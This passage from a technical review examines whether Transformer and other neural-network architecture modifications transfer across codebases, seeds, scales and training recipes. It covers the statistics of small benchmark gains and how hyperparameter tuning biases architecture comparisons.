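| Relative | SwiGLU | 2.127 ± 0.003 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| Learned | ReLU (baseline) | 2.245 ± 0.005 | 1.865 | 69.72 |
| Learned | GeLU | 2.220 ± 0.005 | 1.863 | 70.36 |
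| Learned | SwiGLU | 2.168 ± 0.006 | 1.806 | 70.90 |

SwiGLU clearly lowers the loss. With relative positions, its early loss was 0.055 below the baseline's, about 21 times the standard error of the difference. The gap was still 0.049 at the end of training, and SwiGLU had a similar advantage with learned positions.

GeLU is harder to judge. With relative positions, its early loss is within about one standard error of the baseline's and its final loss matches the baseline's, but it scores 4.1 points higher on SuperGLUE. With learned positions, that lead shrinks to 0.6 points. The study measured seed noise only for the early loss, so we can't tell from the table alone whether four points on SuperGLUE is a large difference.

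The paper contains some indirect evidence about that noise. One variant in its experiments with learned positions uses relative attention and a shared bias, which is how the paper describes its main baseline. This variant scored 74.14 on SuperGLUE, while the main baseline scored 71.66 according to the table and 70.97 according to the text. The variant and the baseline may not be identical, since their early losses differ by 0.012, more than seed noise would normally explain. If 74.14 is the fairer baseline score, GeLU's lead falls to 1.7 points.

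The choice of baseline score also affects many other results. The main table lists 51 variants besides the baseline. Of these, 28 beat the baseline's SuperGLUE score of 71.66, although only 15 have a lower final loss. If the baseline score were 74.14, about 2.5 points higher, only 18 would beat it, so ten variants would look worse than the standard Transformer instead of better.

The scores after fine-tuning are also peak scores. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,500 steps for 262,144 steps and reported the best validation result, so each SuperGLUE or XSum score is the best of about 100 checkpoints. WebQuestions scores move in steps of about 0.26 points, which suggests a small test set of roughly 378 questions, so SwiGLU's 1.3-point lead on that task amounts to about five more correct answers.

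### Why so few of them helped

The modifications that did improve performance mostly fell into three groups. Some were small changes, such as new activation functions or a simpler form of normalisation. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest had been developed in the same codebase, which suggested to Narang and colleagues that gains may depend on implementation details that do not carry over to another codebase.

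A fixed recipe could also have hidden real gains, so the researchers tuned one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. With the standard settings, its early loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, some internal functions, the width and the learning-rate schedule. Only two improved on 2.40, and the better one reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline.

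Tuning closed about 60% of the gap between the Universal Transformer and the baseline. The settings that worked made the model slightly larger and reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of the repetition that distinguishes the Universal Transformer from an ordinary Transformer. A trial of one modification also can't show how much the others would have gained from tuning.

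The paper discusses four other explanations before concluding that modifications often fail to transfer. One is that the codebase is unusual, but a co-author of the original Transformer wrote it, and other teams had used it for state-of-the-art models. Another is that the tasks were a poor choice, but they cover most common uses of Transformers in language processing. A third is that the code contained errors. To check for these, the researchers contacted the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the implementation was correct. The implementations of other techniques could still contain errors.

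The researchers argue that a useful improvement should work with a reasonable range of hyperparameters. They add that if hyperparameters mattered so much, the ones used should have happened to suit at least a few modifications. This second argument is not strong, because the hyperparameters came from T5, an earlier model much like the baseline, and were more likely to suit the baseline than a new module.

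### The 2026 study at 1.2 billion parameters

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer modules and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). Their baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and a design similar to that of Meta's Llama 2 language model. It already contains SwiGLU, one of the clear successes of 2021. The paper tests 19 modifications, although its stated count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline.

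Every variant trained for 44,000 steps with the same optimiser, learning rate and initialisation. The paper gives the total as 23 billion tokens, but its stated batch size would make it 46 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The main score is the average accuracy on twelve tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and predicting the last word of a passage.

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline and two promising modifications, Softpick and QK-Norm, with three seeds each, and the other 17 modifications with one run each. The baseline averaged 48.29%, and its standard deviation across seeds, which served as the study's noise floor, was 0.21 percentage points. It is unclear whether this noise floor includes variation from data order. According to the methods section, the seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, but according to an appendix, the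 data order stayed fixed.

The study measures each difference from the baseline in noise floors and treats differences of more than two as significant. By this rule, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven did not differ significantly from it. Softpick had the largest gain, at 4.5 noise floors, followed by HybridNorm at 3.2 and QK-Norm at 2.5.

Softmax-Cap, one of the seven in the middle, is a useful check on this scale. It limits the attention scores to between −50 and 50, but according to the paper, the limit almost never takes effect with the short texts in this study. The modified model is therefore nearly the same as the baseline, yet it scored 0.25 points higher. Counting it as a fourth baseline run raises the baseline's mean by 0.06 points and leaves its SD at 0.21.

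### What Softpick, QK-Norm and HybridNorm change

Each attention layer has several heads, which use softmax to compute separate sets of attention shares. Because the shares add up to one, a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere, often on the first token. Softpick lets the shares be zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the share of token i, with score xᵢ, as:

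max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|

Tokens with negative scores get no attention, but they still count in the denominator, so training can raise their scores again. Zhao and colleagues tested a different function under the same name. It computes the ordinary softmax shares of n tokens, subtracts 1/n from each and replaces negative results with zero:

max(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n, 0)

For four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the published function gives shares of about 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0. The Tencent version gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. Raising every score by the same amount changes the published function's output but not the Tencent version's.

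The best-supported gain in the 2026 study therefore comes from a new variant and does not replicate the published one. In their own experiments, with one run per variant, Zuhri and colleagues found that the published Softpick performed about as well as softmax at 340 million parameters. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was 2.5 to 6 points less accurate on every task. They suggest that too many attention heads stayed inactive, or that the shares of relevant tokens became too small in long texts.

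QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the layer compares them. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced it for machine translation, dividing each query and key by its length. Zhao and colleagues use a related operation that divides a vector x of H numbers by their typical size:

x / √((x₁² + … + x_H²)/H + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Learned factors then rescale each entry. The operation keeps attention scores from growing too large, and *SwiftQK* (2026) explains that this matters more in larger models and with longer inputs. Several recent series of open language models use QK-Norm.

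HybridNorm changes where a block normalises its numbers. Each layer F has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input X to its output. Pre-Norm normalises only what goes into the layer, while Post-Norm normalises the sum:

Pre-Norm: X + F(Norm(X))
Post-Norm: Norm(X + F(X))

Pre-Norm makes deep networks easier to train, while Post-Norm can give better final performance. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its attention layer normalises the queries, keys and values, and its feed-forward layer uses a form of Post-Norm.

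Zhao and colleagues left out the normalisation of queries, keys and values and used ordinary Pre-Norm in the attention layer. Zhuo and colleagues had also tested this simpler combination. With 550 million parameters, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 20.15, compared with 20.30 for Pre-Norm and 20.00 for the full HybridNorm. The simpler version therefore had about half the gain of the full one.

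### Nineteen tests and the Bonferroni correction

If 19 modules make no difference and each gets an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The correction does not require the tests to be independent, so it still holds when all the modules share a baseline, but it misses more real gains. Less strict methods limit the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Under one of these, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, four more results in the study are significant, including QK-Norm's gain.

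By the paper's calculation, Softpick and HybridNorm pass the Bonferroni correction, and five of the six harmful modifications remain significantly worse than the baseline. (The paper's limitations section states that HybridNorm does not pass, which contradicts the paper's table.) But this calculation treats the noise floor of 0.21 points as if it came from thousands of runs, and it ignores the uncertainty in the baseline's mean.

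With only three baseline runs, both matter a great deal. If a module makes no difference and has the same seed noise as the baseline, a single run of it will land more than two measured noise floors from the baseline's mean about 23% of the time, although the study's significance rule was supposed to have an error rate of 5%. Among 19 such modules, the rule would flag about four on average.

### The two gains with an uncertain noise floor

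A t-test can take this uncertainty into account. For a module with one run, the difference has to be divided by the noise floor times √(1 + 1/3), where the 1/3 comes from the uncertainty of a mean of three baseline runs. HybridNorm led by 0.67 points, so:

t = 0.67 / (0.208 × √(4/3)) ≈ 2.8

Three baseline runs leave two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.11, which is not significant even at the usual 5% level. The paper's method gives 0.0014 for the same lead.

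Softpick has three runs. Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0053 from a Welch's t-test, which would be convincing for one planned comparison but is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The test has little power because it estimates a separate SD for each variant from three runs. If all variants have the same seed noise, pooling the variances of the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm is better, and gives an SD of 0.17 points with six degrees of freedom. Softpick's t-value is then about 6.7 and its p-value is 0.0006, below the corrected threshold.

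In the table below, the paper's method treats the noise floor as exact and uses one run per module. The next column uses the paper's Welch's t-tests for the modules with three runs and results recalculated from the published scores for the others. All results in the pooled column are recalculated. A result passes the Bonferroni correction if its p-value is below 0.0026.

| Modification | Runs | Difference in points | p, paper's method | p, without pooling | p, pooled variances |
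|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (Tencent version) | 3 | +0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| QK-Norm | 3 | +0.64 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| HybridNorm (Tencent version) | 1 | +0.67 | 0.0014 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LayerScale | 1 | −0.91 | 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| HyperConnections | 1 | −2.03 | below 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |

Softpick passes and HybridNorm fails when the variances are pooled. QK-Norm and LayerScale, a module that scales down each layer's contribution, both narrowly fail. The three modifications with the largest losses, 6 to 16 points, pass under every method.

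Pooling assumes that the measured modules have equal seed noise, which nine runs can hardly test. The three measured SDs, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.13 points, are compatible with equal noise, but three runs per module could easily miss a twofold difference. LayerScale, HyperConnections and HybridNorm may also have different seed noise from the three modules used for the estimate.

Two other analyses in the paper add less support than they seem to. One resamples the three runs of each variant many times, and Softpick and QK-Norm beat the baseline every time. This is guaranteed whenever all three runs of a new variant beat all three baseline runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the variant and the baseline were equally good.

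The other analysis combines separate tests of the twelve tasks and gives p-values of 0.0044 for Softpick and 0.0074 for QK-Norm. When the tasks are correlated, this method gives p-values that are too small, although the paper calls it conservative in that case. A run that happens to be good may do well on many tasks at once, and the method counts each of them as independent evidence. Even without this problem, neither p-value would pass the Bonferroni correction.

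### One unlucky baseline can lift every module

All 19 differences in the study use the same baseline mean, which comes from three runs. Its standard error is the noise floor divided by √3, or 0.12 points. If those runs scored worse than the true baseline average by that amount, every module's lead is 0.12 points too high. Subtracting 0.12 points from the six apparent improvements would bring four of them below twice the noise floor, leaving only Softpick and HybridNorm.

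Six of the seven modifications that the study could not distinguish from the baseline scored higher than it, which fits this possibility. Several small real improvements would also produce this pattern. More baseline runs would help with every comparison. More runs of each module would not settle the matter, because they would still be measured against the same three baseline runs.

The problem is greater in the study's second experiment, which repeated 12 modifications and the baseline with 3 billion parameters, using one baseline run. Training broke down, or diverged, for three modifications. Two known failures, Sigmoid Attention and AttnRes, again did much worse than the baseline. The remaining seven, which had all scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, did so again by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

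Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction of an effect carries over to the larger size even though the ranking does not. All seven modules beat the baseline, but this would happen one time in 8 even if none of them made a difference. The eight models (seven modified and one baseline) would then be eight draws from the same distribution, and the baseline would have a 1 in 8 chance of scoring lowest. The chance would be only 1 in 128 if the seven comparisons were independent, but they share one baseline.

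The sizes of the gaps are better evidence than their signs. The seven modified models scored between 50.8% and 51.6%, with an SD of 0.28 points, while the baseline scored 49.9%. If all eight scores came from one normal distribution, the baseline would be this far from the mean of the others less than 1% of the time. So the modified models as a group are probably better than this baseline run, which could be because some of the modules help or because something went wrong in that run. Two more baseline runs would help a lot in telling which explanation is right.

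The seven modules' average lead over the baseline also rose, from 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 1.2 points at 3 billion. Modules can become more useful in larger models, but a low baseline score at the larger size would also raise all seven leads by the same amount.

Comparing the modified models with one another avoids relying on the shared baseline. Three of the seven contain QK-Norm, alone or with another module, and these ranked in the top three. A random order would produce this result one time in 35. Nobody predicted the pattern in advance, so it is only suggestive, but it agrees with the three-seed result at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues, working in a different codebase, also found a small improvement from QK-Norm, with a perplexity of 20.22 against 20.30. QK-Norm misses the Bonferroni threshold, but more independent sources support it than support either of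 the two modules the paper singles out.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* also reports a repeat of the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline on different hardware, with average scores of 48.20% and 48.21%. This agreement was partly luck, since differences of up to 2.9 points on single tasks happened to cancel. With a noise floor of 0.21 points, two runs would agree this closely only about 3% of the time. The repeat makes a serious hardware fault unlikely but does not show that scores are reproducible to a hundredth of a point.

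### Three failed runs of HybridNorm

HybridNorm was one of the modules that diverged at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds at that size, and all three runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked. The size of the gradients (the signals that determine each weight update) stayed in the same range as in the stable baseline until just before the runs diverged, so monitoring it, a common way to detect instability, provided almost no warning.

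All three runs failed, which rules out a rare accident. The 95% interval for the true failure rate is 29% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to Post-Norm, which is known to make deep networks unstable. This is plausible, but the similar timing across seeds shows only that the failure is repeatable under this recipe. A run with a lower learning rate, or with Pre-Norm in the feed-forward layer and everything else unchanged, would test the cause more directly.

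The Tencent version that failed was also simpler than the published HybridNorm. Zhuo and colleagues trained the full version without trouble in a 29-layer network, one layer deeper than Tencent's, while a pure Post-Norm network of that depth did not converge. Their network had only 543 million parameters, so its stability does not guarantee that the full version would train at 3 billion.

### Small rises in loss and large falls in accuracy

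The 2021 study used the pretraining loss as a guide to performance on other tasks. Across its variants, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summaries and 0.69 for WebQuestions. The 2026 study found two modules for which the pretraining loss was a poor guide.

| Modification | Validation loss | Change in loss | Average accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
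| Baseline | 2.489 | – | 48.3% | – |
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | −0.5% | 48.8% | +0.5 points |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | +2.3% | 32.2% | −16.1 points |
| SSMax | 2.563 | +3.0% | 42.1% | −6.2 points |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | +13.2% | 42.2% | −6.1 points |

Sigmoid Attention computes each token's attention weight separately, without making the weights add up to one. SSMax keeps softmax but multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. AttnRes lets each layer use the outputs of all earlier layers. SSMax and AttnRes reduced accuracy by about the same amount, although AttnRes increased the loss more than four times as much as SSMax did.

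The loss is clearly worse for both of the attention modules that failed, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy they lose. Zhao and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that a ranking by loss would have missed these failures and placed them near the baseline. The loss increases by only 2% or 3%, but Sigmoid Attention's increase of 0.058 is about five times as large as QK-Norm's improvement and four times the difference between the two baseline runs on different hardware.

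The paper's breakdown of the lost accuracy by task is not reliable, though its averages may be correct. It reports that Sigmoid Attention fell from 42% to almost zero on LAMBADA, the task of predicting a passage's last word, and lost 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. Those losses would reduce the twelve-task average by at most 11 points, not the reported 16. For SSMax, it reports losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task and no large drop on any task, which is inconsistent with the reported average loss of 6.2.

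The implementation offers a simpler reason for Sigmoid Attention's trouble with finding one important word. The Tencent version is:

weight = sigmoid(score + b) / n

The sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1, b is a learned offset that starts at zero, and n is the number of tokens in the text. With 1,024 tokens, no token can have a weight above 1/1,024, however well it matches. The network can partly compensate by making the values larger, but that also amplifies the output when many tokens match.

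*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) sets b to −log n instead of dividing by n. This makes the weights small at first but lets a single token reach a weight close to 1. In their experiments, sigmoid attention with this setting or another way of keeping the initial output small matched softmax in language, vision and speech. The 16-point loss therefore counts against one way of building sigmoid attention, but doesn't show that the published design fails at this scale.

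The SSMax result also conflicts with the module's original paper, *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, in which Nakanishi (2025) found that replacing softmax with SSMax lowered the training loss by about 0.008 in a model with 162 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues state that their initial scaling nearly matches the baseline's, but they compare a number that divides the scores with one that multiplies them. By their formula, the scores start about eight times larger than in ordinary attention. This may not explain the failure, because Nakanishi tested a version that makes the scores about seven times larger at the same text length, and it still trained slightly better than softmax. Model size, training length or another implementation detail could be responsible.

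### What the fixed recipe leaves open

Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, one English corpus, their twelve tasks and their shared recipe. They selected the modifications by hand, so the fraction that failed is not an estimate of how often new modules fail in general. They acknowledge that most results come from single runs, that the noise at 3 billion parameters is unknown and that the modules that diverged might train well with other settings.

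Some of the modules had also shown benefits under very different conditions. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original results for HyperConnections, which carries information between layers along parallel paths, came from a far larger model in which each token uses only some of the weights. The study's version also leaves out part of the published design because the shared code could not support it.

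They reply that tuning each module separately would bring back the unequal effort that a shared recipe is meant to remove. They also point out that Softpick and QK-Norm improved the model without any tuning. This shows that a module can succeed under the shared recipe, but it doesn't rule out that the modules that failed would help with their own settings.

Zhuo and colleagues found that whether HybridNorm beat Pre-Norm depended on how they chose the initial weights. They tested both designs with three initialisation methods. With the method that suited Pre-Norm best, HybridNorm had a slightly worse perplexity, 20.44 against 20.29. With another, it did better, at 20.00 against 20.44. When each design used its best method, HybridNorm led by 0.29. A study that fixed the method in advance could have found a loss or an exaggerated gain, depending on its choice.

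## Holding everything else fixed: budgets, tuning and implementation

A module swap should change only one thing, but a new module usually also changes the network's size, speed, memory use or best learning rate. Researchers can match only some of these, so each comparison shows which module is better under the matched conditions, not in general. Training settings matter as much as size. When researchers retuned old baselines, some published rankings reversed and others held.

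### One new module and four budgets

Suppose a Transformer has 12 blocks and represents each token with d = 768 numbers. In each block, the attention layer has 4d² weights and the feed-forward layer has 8d², so the 12 blocks have 85 million weights in total. Replacing attention with a recurrent module that has 6d² weights raises the total by 17%, to 99 million.

The new variant does not need more computation, though. Each weight takes about one multiplication per token, but attention also compares tokens with each other. In a text of 1,536 tokens, a token has about 768 earlier ones on average. Comparing its query with their keys and averaging their values takes about 2 × 768 × d multiplications, which is 2d² when d = 768. Together with the 4d² for its weights, attention takes about 6d² multiplications per token, the same as the new module if that module's memory updates need little computation.

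| Matched budget | What the researcher changes | What still differs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Cuts the new variant's feed-forward layers from 8d² to 6d² weights | The new variant does 14% less computation per token | Which design makes better use of a given number of weights? |
| Computation per token | Nothing | The new variant has 17% more weights | Which design gets a better score from the same arithmetic? |
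| Training time, if a step takes 25% longer with the new module | Stops the new variant after 80% as many steps | The new variant sees 20% less data and has 17% more weights | Which design is better for a fixed time on this hardware with this code? |
| Memory for earlier tokens, if the new module stores 256d numbers per block | Limits attention to the latest 128 tokens | The baseline can't look further back and does about 12% less computation | Which design is better on a device with little memory? |

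How the researcher matches the models also affects the result. The researcher could match parameter counts by removing two blocks instead of shrinking the feed-forward layers, but the shallower network might score differently.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with several recurrent modules at nearly equal parameter counts, letting the number of layers vary from 20 to 24. The best model after 15 billion training tokens used Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent module with a fine-grained forgetting mechanism, and had a loss of 2.273. A model with the simpler DeltaNet module had a loss of 2.299 but trained fast enough to process 18% more tokens in the same time. The experiment does not show which would be better at equal training time, and each result comes from one run.

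Speed also depends on text length. In the same study, a training step with attention took about 1.3 times as long as one with a purely recurrent network at 4,000 tokens, but 3.5 times as long at 32,000. A comparison at equal training time can therefore have different outcomes for short and long texts.

Two networks can have the same total number of weights but divide them differently within each block. Gated linear attention (GLA) is a recurrent module that gradually fades its memory and adds each new token to it. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first reads what the memory already holds for the current token and stores only the correction. Allen-Zhu notes that GLA's standard version has 4d² weights in the recurrent layer and 8d² in the feed-forward layer, while GDN's has 6d² in each. GDN's memory is also 1.5 times as large. Comparing the standard versions therefore changes the memory update rule, the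 division of weights and the memory size all at once.

Allen-Zhu gave both modules the same division of weights and the same memory size. For Mamba2, a third recurrent module, this meant replacing half of its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, so the Mamba2 results apply to a modified design.

### Two positions on hyperparameters

A shared recipe tests whether a module works as a drop-in replacement, which is what matters to someone who wants to change one layer of an existing system and can't run a new hyperparameter search. It also fixes the settings before anyone sees a result, so researchers can't try more of them for a module they invented. The 2026 study of 19 Transformer modifications used a shared recipe for this reason. A shared recipe also takes less computation, and the runs needed to try ten learning rates could be used for ten seeds instead.

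One reason to tune each variant is that a shared training recipe can implicitly favour one of them. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of the architecture A, the training recipe T and the measurement noise N. The best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so researchers would ideally compare each under its own best recipe, which the paper calls unrealistic. Developers of a large model will tune it anyway, so a tuned comparison is also closer to the choice they face.

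A simple model shows how a recipe developed on the baseline favours it. Let x be the logarithm of the learning rate to base 2, so that adding 1 to x doubles the rate. Suppose the losses of baseline A and new variant B are:

L_A(x) = m_A + c(x − x_A)²

L_B(x) = m_B + c(x − x_B)²

Here m is a variant's lowest possible loss, its best learning rate is at x_A or x_B, and c determines how quickly the loss rises away from that point. If researchers train both variants at the baseline's best rate, B's measured advantage is:

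L_A − L_B = (m_A − m_B) − c(x_B − x_A)²

The last term can only reduce B's advantage. Cerruti and colleagues found that, with the AdamW optimiser, models with attention trained best at a learning rate of about 0.0003 and those with DeltaNet or GDN at about 0.001, a difference of 1.74 doublings. If c is 0.01, the shared rate reduces the new variant's measured advantage by 0.03, so a true advantage of 0.02 would look like a disadvantage of 0.01. The bias favours the new module if researchers develop a training recipe for it and then apply that recipe to the baseline.

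Cerruti and colleagues may have had this problem in their main comparison. They found the best learning rates in short runs of about one billion tokens, but their records list 0.0003 as the default for GDN with AdamW in the 15-billion-token runs. GDN may therefore be better than its AdamW scores suggest, unless the best rate falls with longer training. Part of the gain they report from Muon, a newer optimiser, could also be due to the AdamW learning rate.

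The choice of shared learning rate can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) tested a method that sets a different learning rate for each layer. Because this can also lower the overall rate, the experiment included a control that only lowered the rate. With a base rate of 0.01, the control scored worse than the unchanged baseline in all six architectures, by 2.9 points on average. With a base rate of 0.1, it scored better in four of the six and averaged 1.8 points above the baseline. A new module that makes updates smaller could likewise look useful only because the shared rate was too high.

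### What equal tuning requires

Equal tuning needs rules for setting the search range, because the same ten learning rates may surround one variant's optimum and miss the other's. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), a study of an optimiser change, fits a quadratic curve to the results of a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and extends the grid whenever the estimated optimum lies at the edge.

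A model's reported score also depends on how many runs it is chosen from. Allen-Zhu trained every model at its two or three best learning rates, chosen in a wider search, and reported the best score for each task. At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, the recurrent models were trained at three rates and the Transformers at two. The best of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the best of two. If scores on each task have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the extra rate adds about 0.28 points to the recurrent models' average. With Canon layers (described below), GLA led the Transformer by 0.4 points at 3 billion parameters, so selection could explain much of that lead.

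Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the settings on validation data and then retraining each variant with new seeds. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained their best models this way in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. The scores found during tuning were about one standard deviation better than the average of the new runs.

### Two image networks, two recipes

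Wightman and colleagues tested the effect of the training recipe directly. They put considerable effort into developing one recipe for ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, and another for DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size. Each recipe used 300 passes through the ImageNet training images. They then trained both networks with both recipes.

| Network | Accuracy with ResNet-50's recipe | Accuracy with DeiT-S's recipe |
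|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beat the other under its own recipe, but ResNet-50's lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence. Over 100 other seeds, ResNet-50 averaged 79.72% with its own recipe, only 0.1 points above DeiT-S's single score.

The 1.5-point change in the gap is better supported. DeiT-S went from 0.3 points behind ResNet-50 to 1.2 points ahead. If all four runs have the SD of 0.10 points measured for ResNet-50, this change has an SD of only 0.2 points. With each network's own recipe, DeiT-S led by 0.5 points.

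The same paper trained several modified versions of ResNet-50, which allows two comparisons close to module swaps. ResNet-50-D changes the first layers and the layers that shrink the image. SE-ResNet-50 adds squeeze-and-excitation, a module that rescales the network's channels according to the image.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50-D | SE-ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published scores | 76.1% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
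| 600 passes | 80.4% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| 300 passes | 79.8% | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| 100 passes, smaller training images | 78.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% |

ResNet-50-D gains 0.3 to 0.6 points over the plain ResNet-50 when both are trained with the same recipe, but 3.2 points when their published scores are compared. Adding squeeze-and-excitation changes the score by +0.3 to −1.1 points, depending on the recipe. Wightman and colleagues designed all three recipes for the plain ResNet-50, so these comparisons may disadvantage the modified versions.

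The recipes also suited some other networks poorly. With the 600-pass recipe, the larger ResNet-152 improved from 78.3% to 82.0%, while the vision Transformer ViT-B fell from 81.8% to 80.4%.

### Architecture search and training tricks

Architecture search uses a program to choose modules from a set of options, called the search space. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they compared eight architectures found by the search with eight drawn at random from the same search space, and trained both groups the same way.

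The searches improved little on random architectures. On CIFAR-10, the largest average gain was 0.69 points. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones.

Training made a larger difference. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from one widely used search space with ten recipes, and the most elaborate recipe scored over 3 points higher than the simplest. It included training changes such as stronger augmentation and 1,500 passes over the data instead of 600, but it also widened the network, so some of the gain came from a larger model.

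They then trained 214 random architectures from this search space using the same recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with an SD of 0.23 points. The paper describes the scores as within one percentage point of each other, but they range from 96.18% to 97.56%, a spread of 1.4 points. Even a deliberately worse set of operations reduced the average by only 0.18 points.

Seed noise accounts for part of this small spread. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with a second seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is normal, a single run has an SD of about 0.12 points, so seed noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 scores. About 74% of pairs of architectures ranked in the same order under both seeds.

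All 214 networks in the study shared a structure that experts had designed by hand, and only the operations inside it varied, so the study does not show that architecture hardly matters in general. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposes both the architecture and the training recipe, which allows much larger changes. Tuning the recipe of the model's first architecture helped on all six tasks, but searching for a better architecture helped far more on five of them.

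### The convolutional stem

A vision Transformer begins with a stem, the module that turns an image into tokens. The standard patch stem cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each square into a token in one step. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) replaced this stem with a short stack of small, overlapping convolutions.

The new variant has one fewer Transformer block than the baseline because its new stem needs about as much computation as one block. In one pair of models, the variant used 17.7 billion operations per image and the baseline used 17.5 billion. A pass through the data took 11.4 minutes for the variant and 11.5 for the baseline. The new variant had 6% fewer weights, so extra parameters can't explain its higher accuracy.

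To test how much the results depended on tuning, Xiao and colleagues trained each model 64 times for 50 passes, with random learning rates and weight decays around that model's own optimum. With SGD, an optimiser that does not adapt the step size to each weight, about 60% of the larger convolutional model's runs came within 4 points of its best result. Most of the patch-stem runs failed to converge, and fewer than 20% came that close to their model's best.

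This robustness is an advantage in itself, because it makes a good setting easier to find. It also means that the measured gain depends heavily on the recipe. These are the error rates for a model with about 4 billion operations per image:

| Recipe | Patch stem | Convolutional stem | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 50 passes | 33.0% | 24.7% | 8.3 |
| AdamW, 50 passes | 27.7% | 24.0% | 3.7 |
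| AdamW, 100 passes | 23.3% | 20.9% | 2.4 |
| AdamW, 400 passes | 19.6% | 18.6% | 1.0 |

The new stem is better in every row, but a researcher could report a gain of 1 point or 8 depending on the optimiser and the length of training. Much of the benefit is faster and easier training. Even the gain of 1.0 point is well above the 0.1 to 0.2 points that the paper treats as noise, and the three other model sizes gained 0.9 to 3.0 points after 400 passes.

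For these final runs, Xiao and colleagues compromised between a shared recipe and separate tuning. They used the same augmentation, training length and weight averaging for both stems. They tuned only the learning rate and weight decay, and found that one pair of values worked for both stems at most sizes.

*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) confirms that the stem interacts with the training recipe. With the patch stem and AdamW, training crashed at a learning rate of 0.001, but a longer warmup fixed this and gave 80.0% accuracy. At a rate of 0.0005, replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. With the convolutional stem, the newer optimiser SAM also no longer had an advantage over AdamW.

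### When researchers retuned old baselines

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, introduced in 1997, with two newer recurrent modules for language models, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by architecture search. Each model had a fixed total number of weights. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and how to split the weights between the word representations and the recurrent part. The tuner needed thousands of trials to converge.

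On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the published perplexities were 69.0 for a large LSTM and 65.4 for the RHN. After tuning, the best LSTM reached 58.3, the cell found by architecture search 59.7 and the RHN 62.2. Retraining with new seeds suggested that a difference of 1.0 was reliable. Melis and colleagues think the LSTM improved most because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it.

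The LSTM had some advantage because it was tested with one, two and four layers, while the other modules were each tested at a single depth. With one layer, it scored 59.5, about the same as the searched cell. The RHN trailed by too much for the extra depths to be the likely explanation, so the experiment supports the LSTM's lead over the RHN better than its lead over the searched cell.

Copying settings from another dataset can also severely handicap a model. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the settings from Penn Treebank and 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2. The tuned RHN scored 75.6 and the tuned searched cell 69.8, so with copied settings the LSTM would have come last instead of first.

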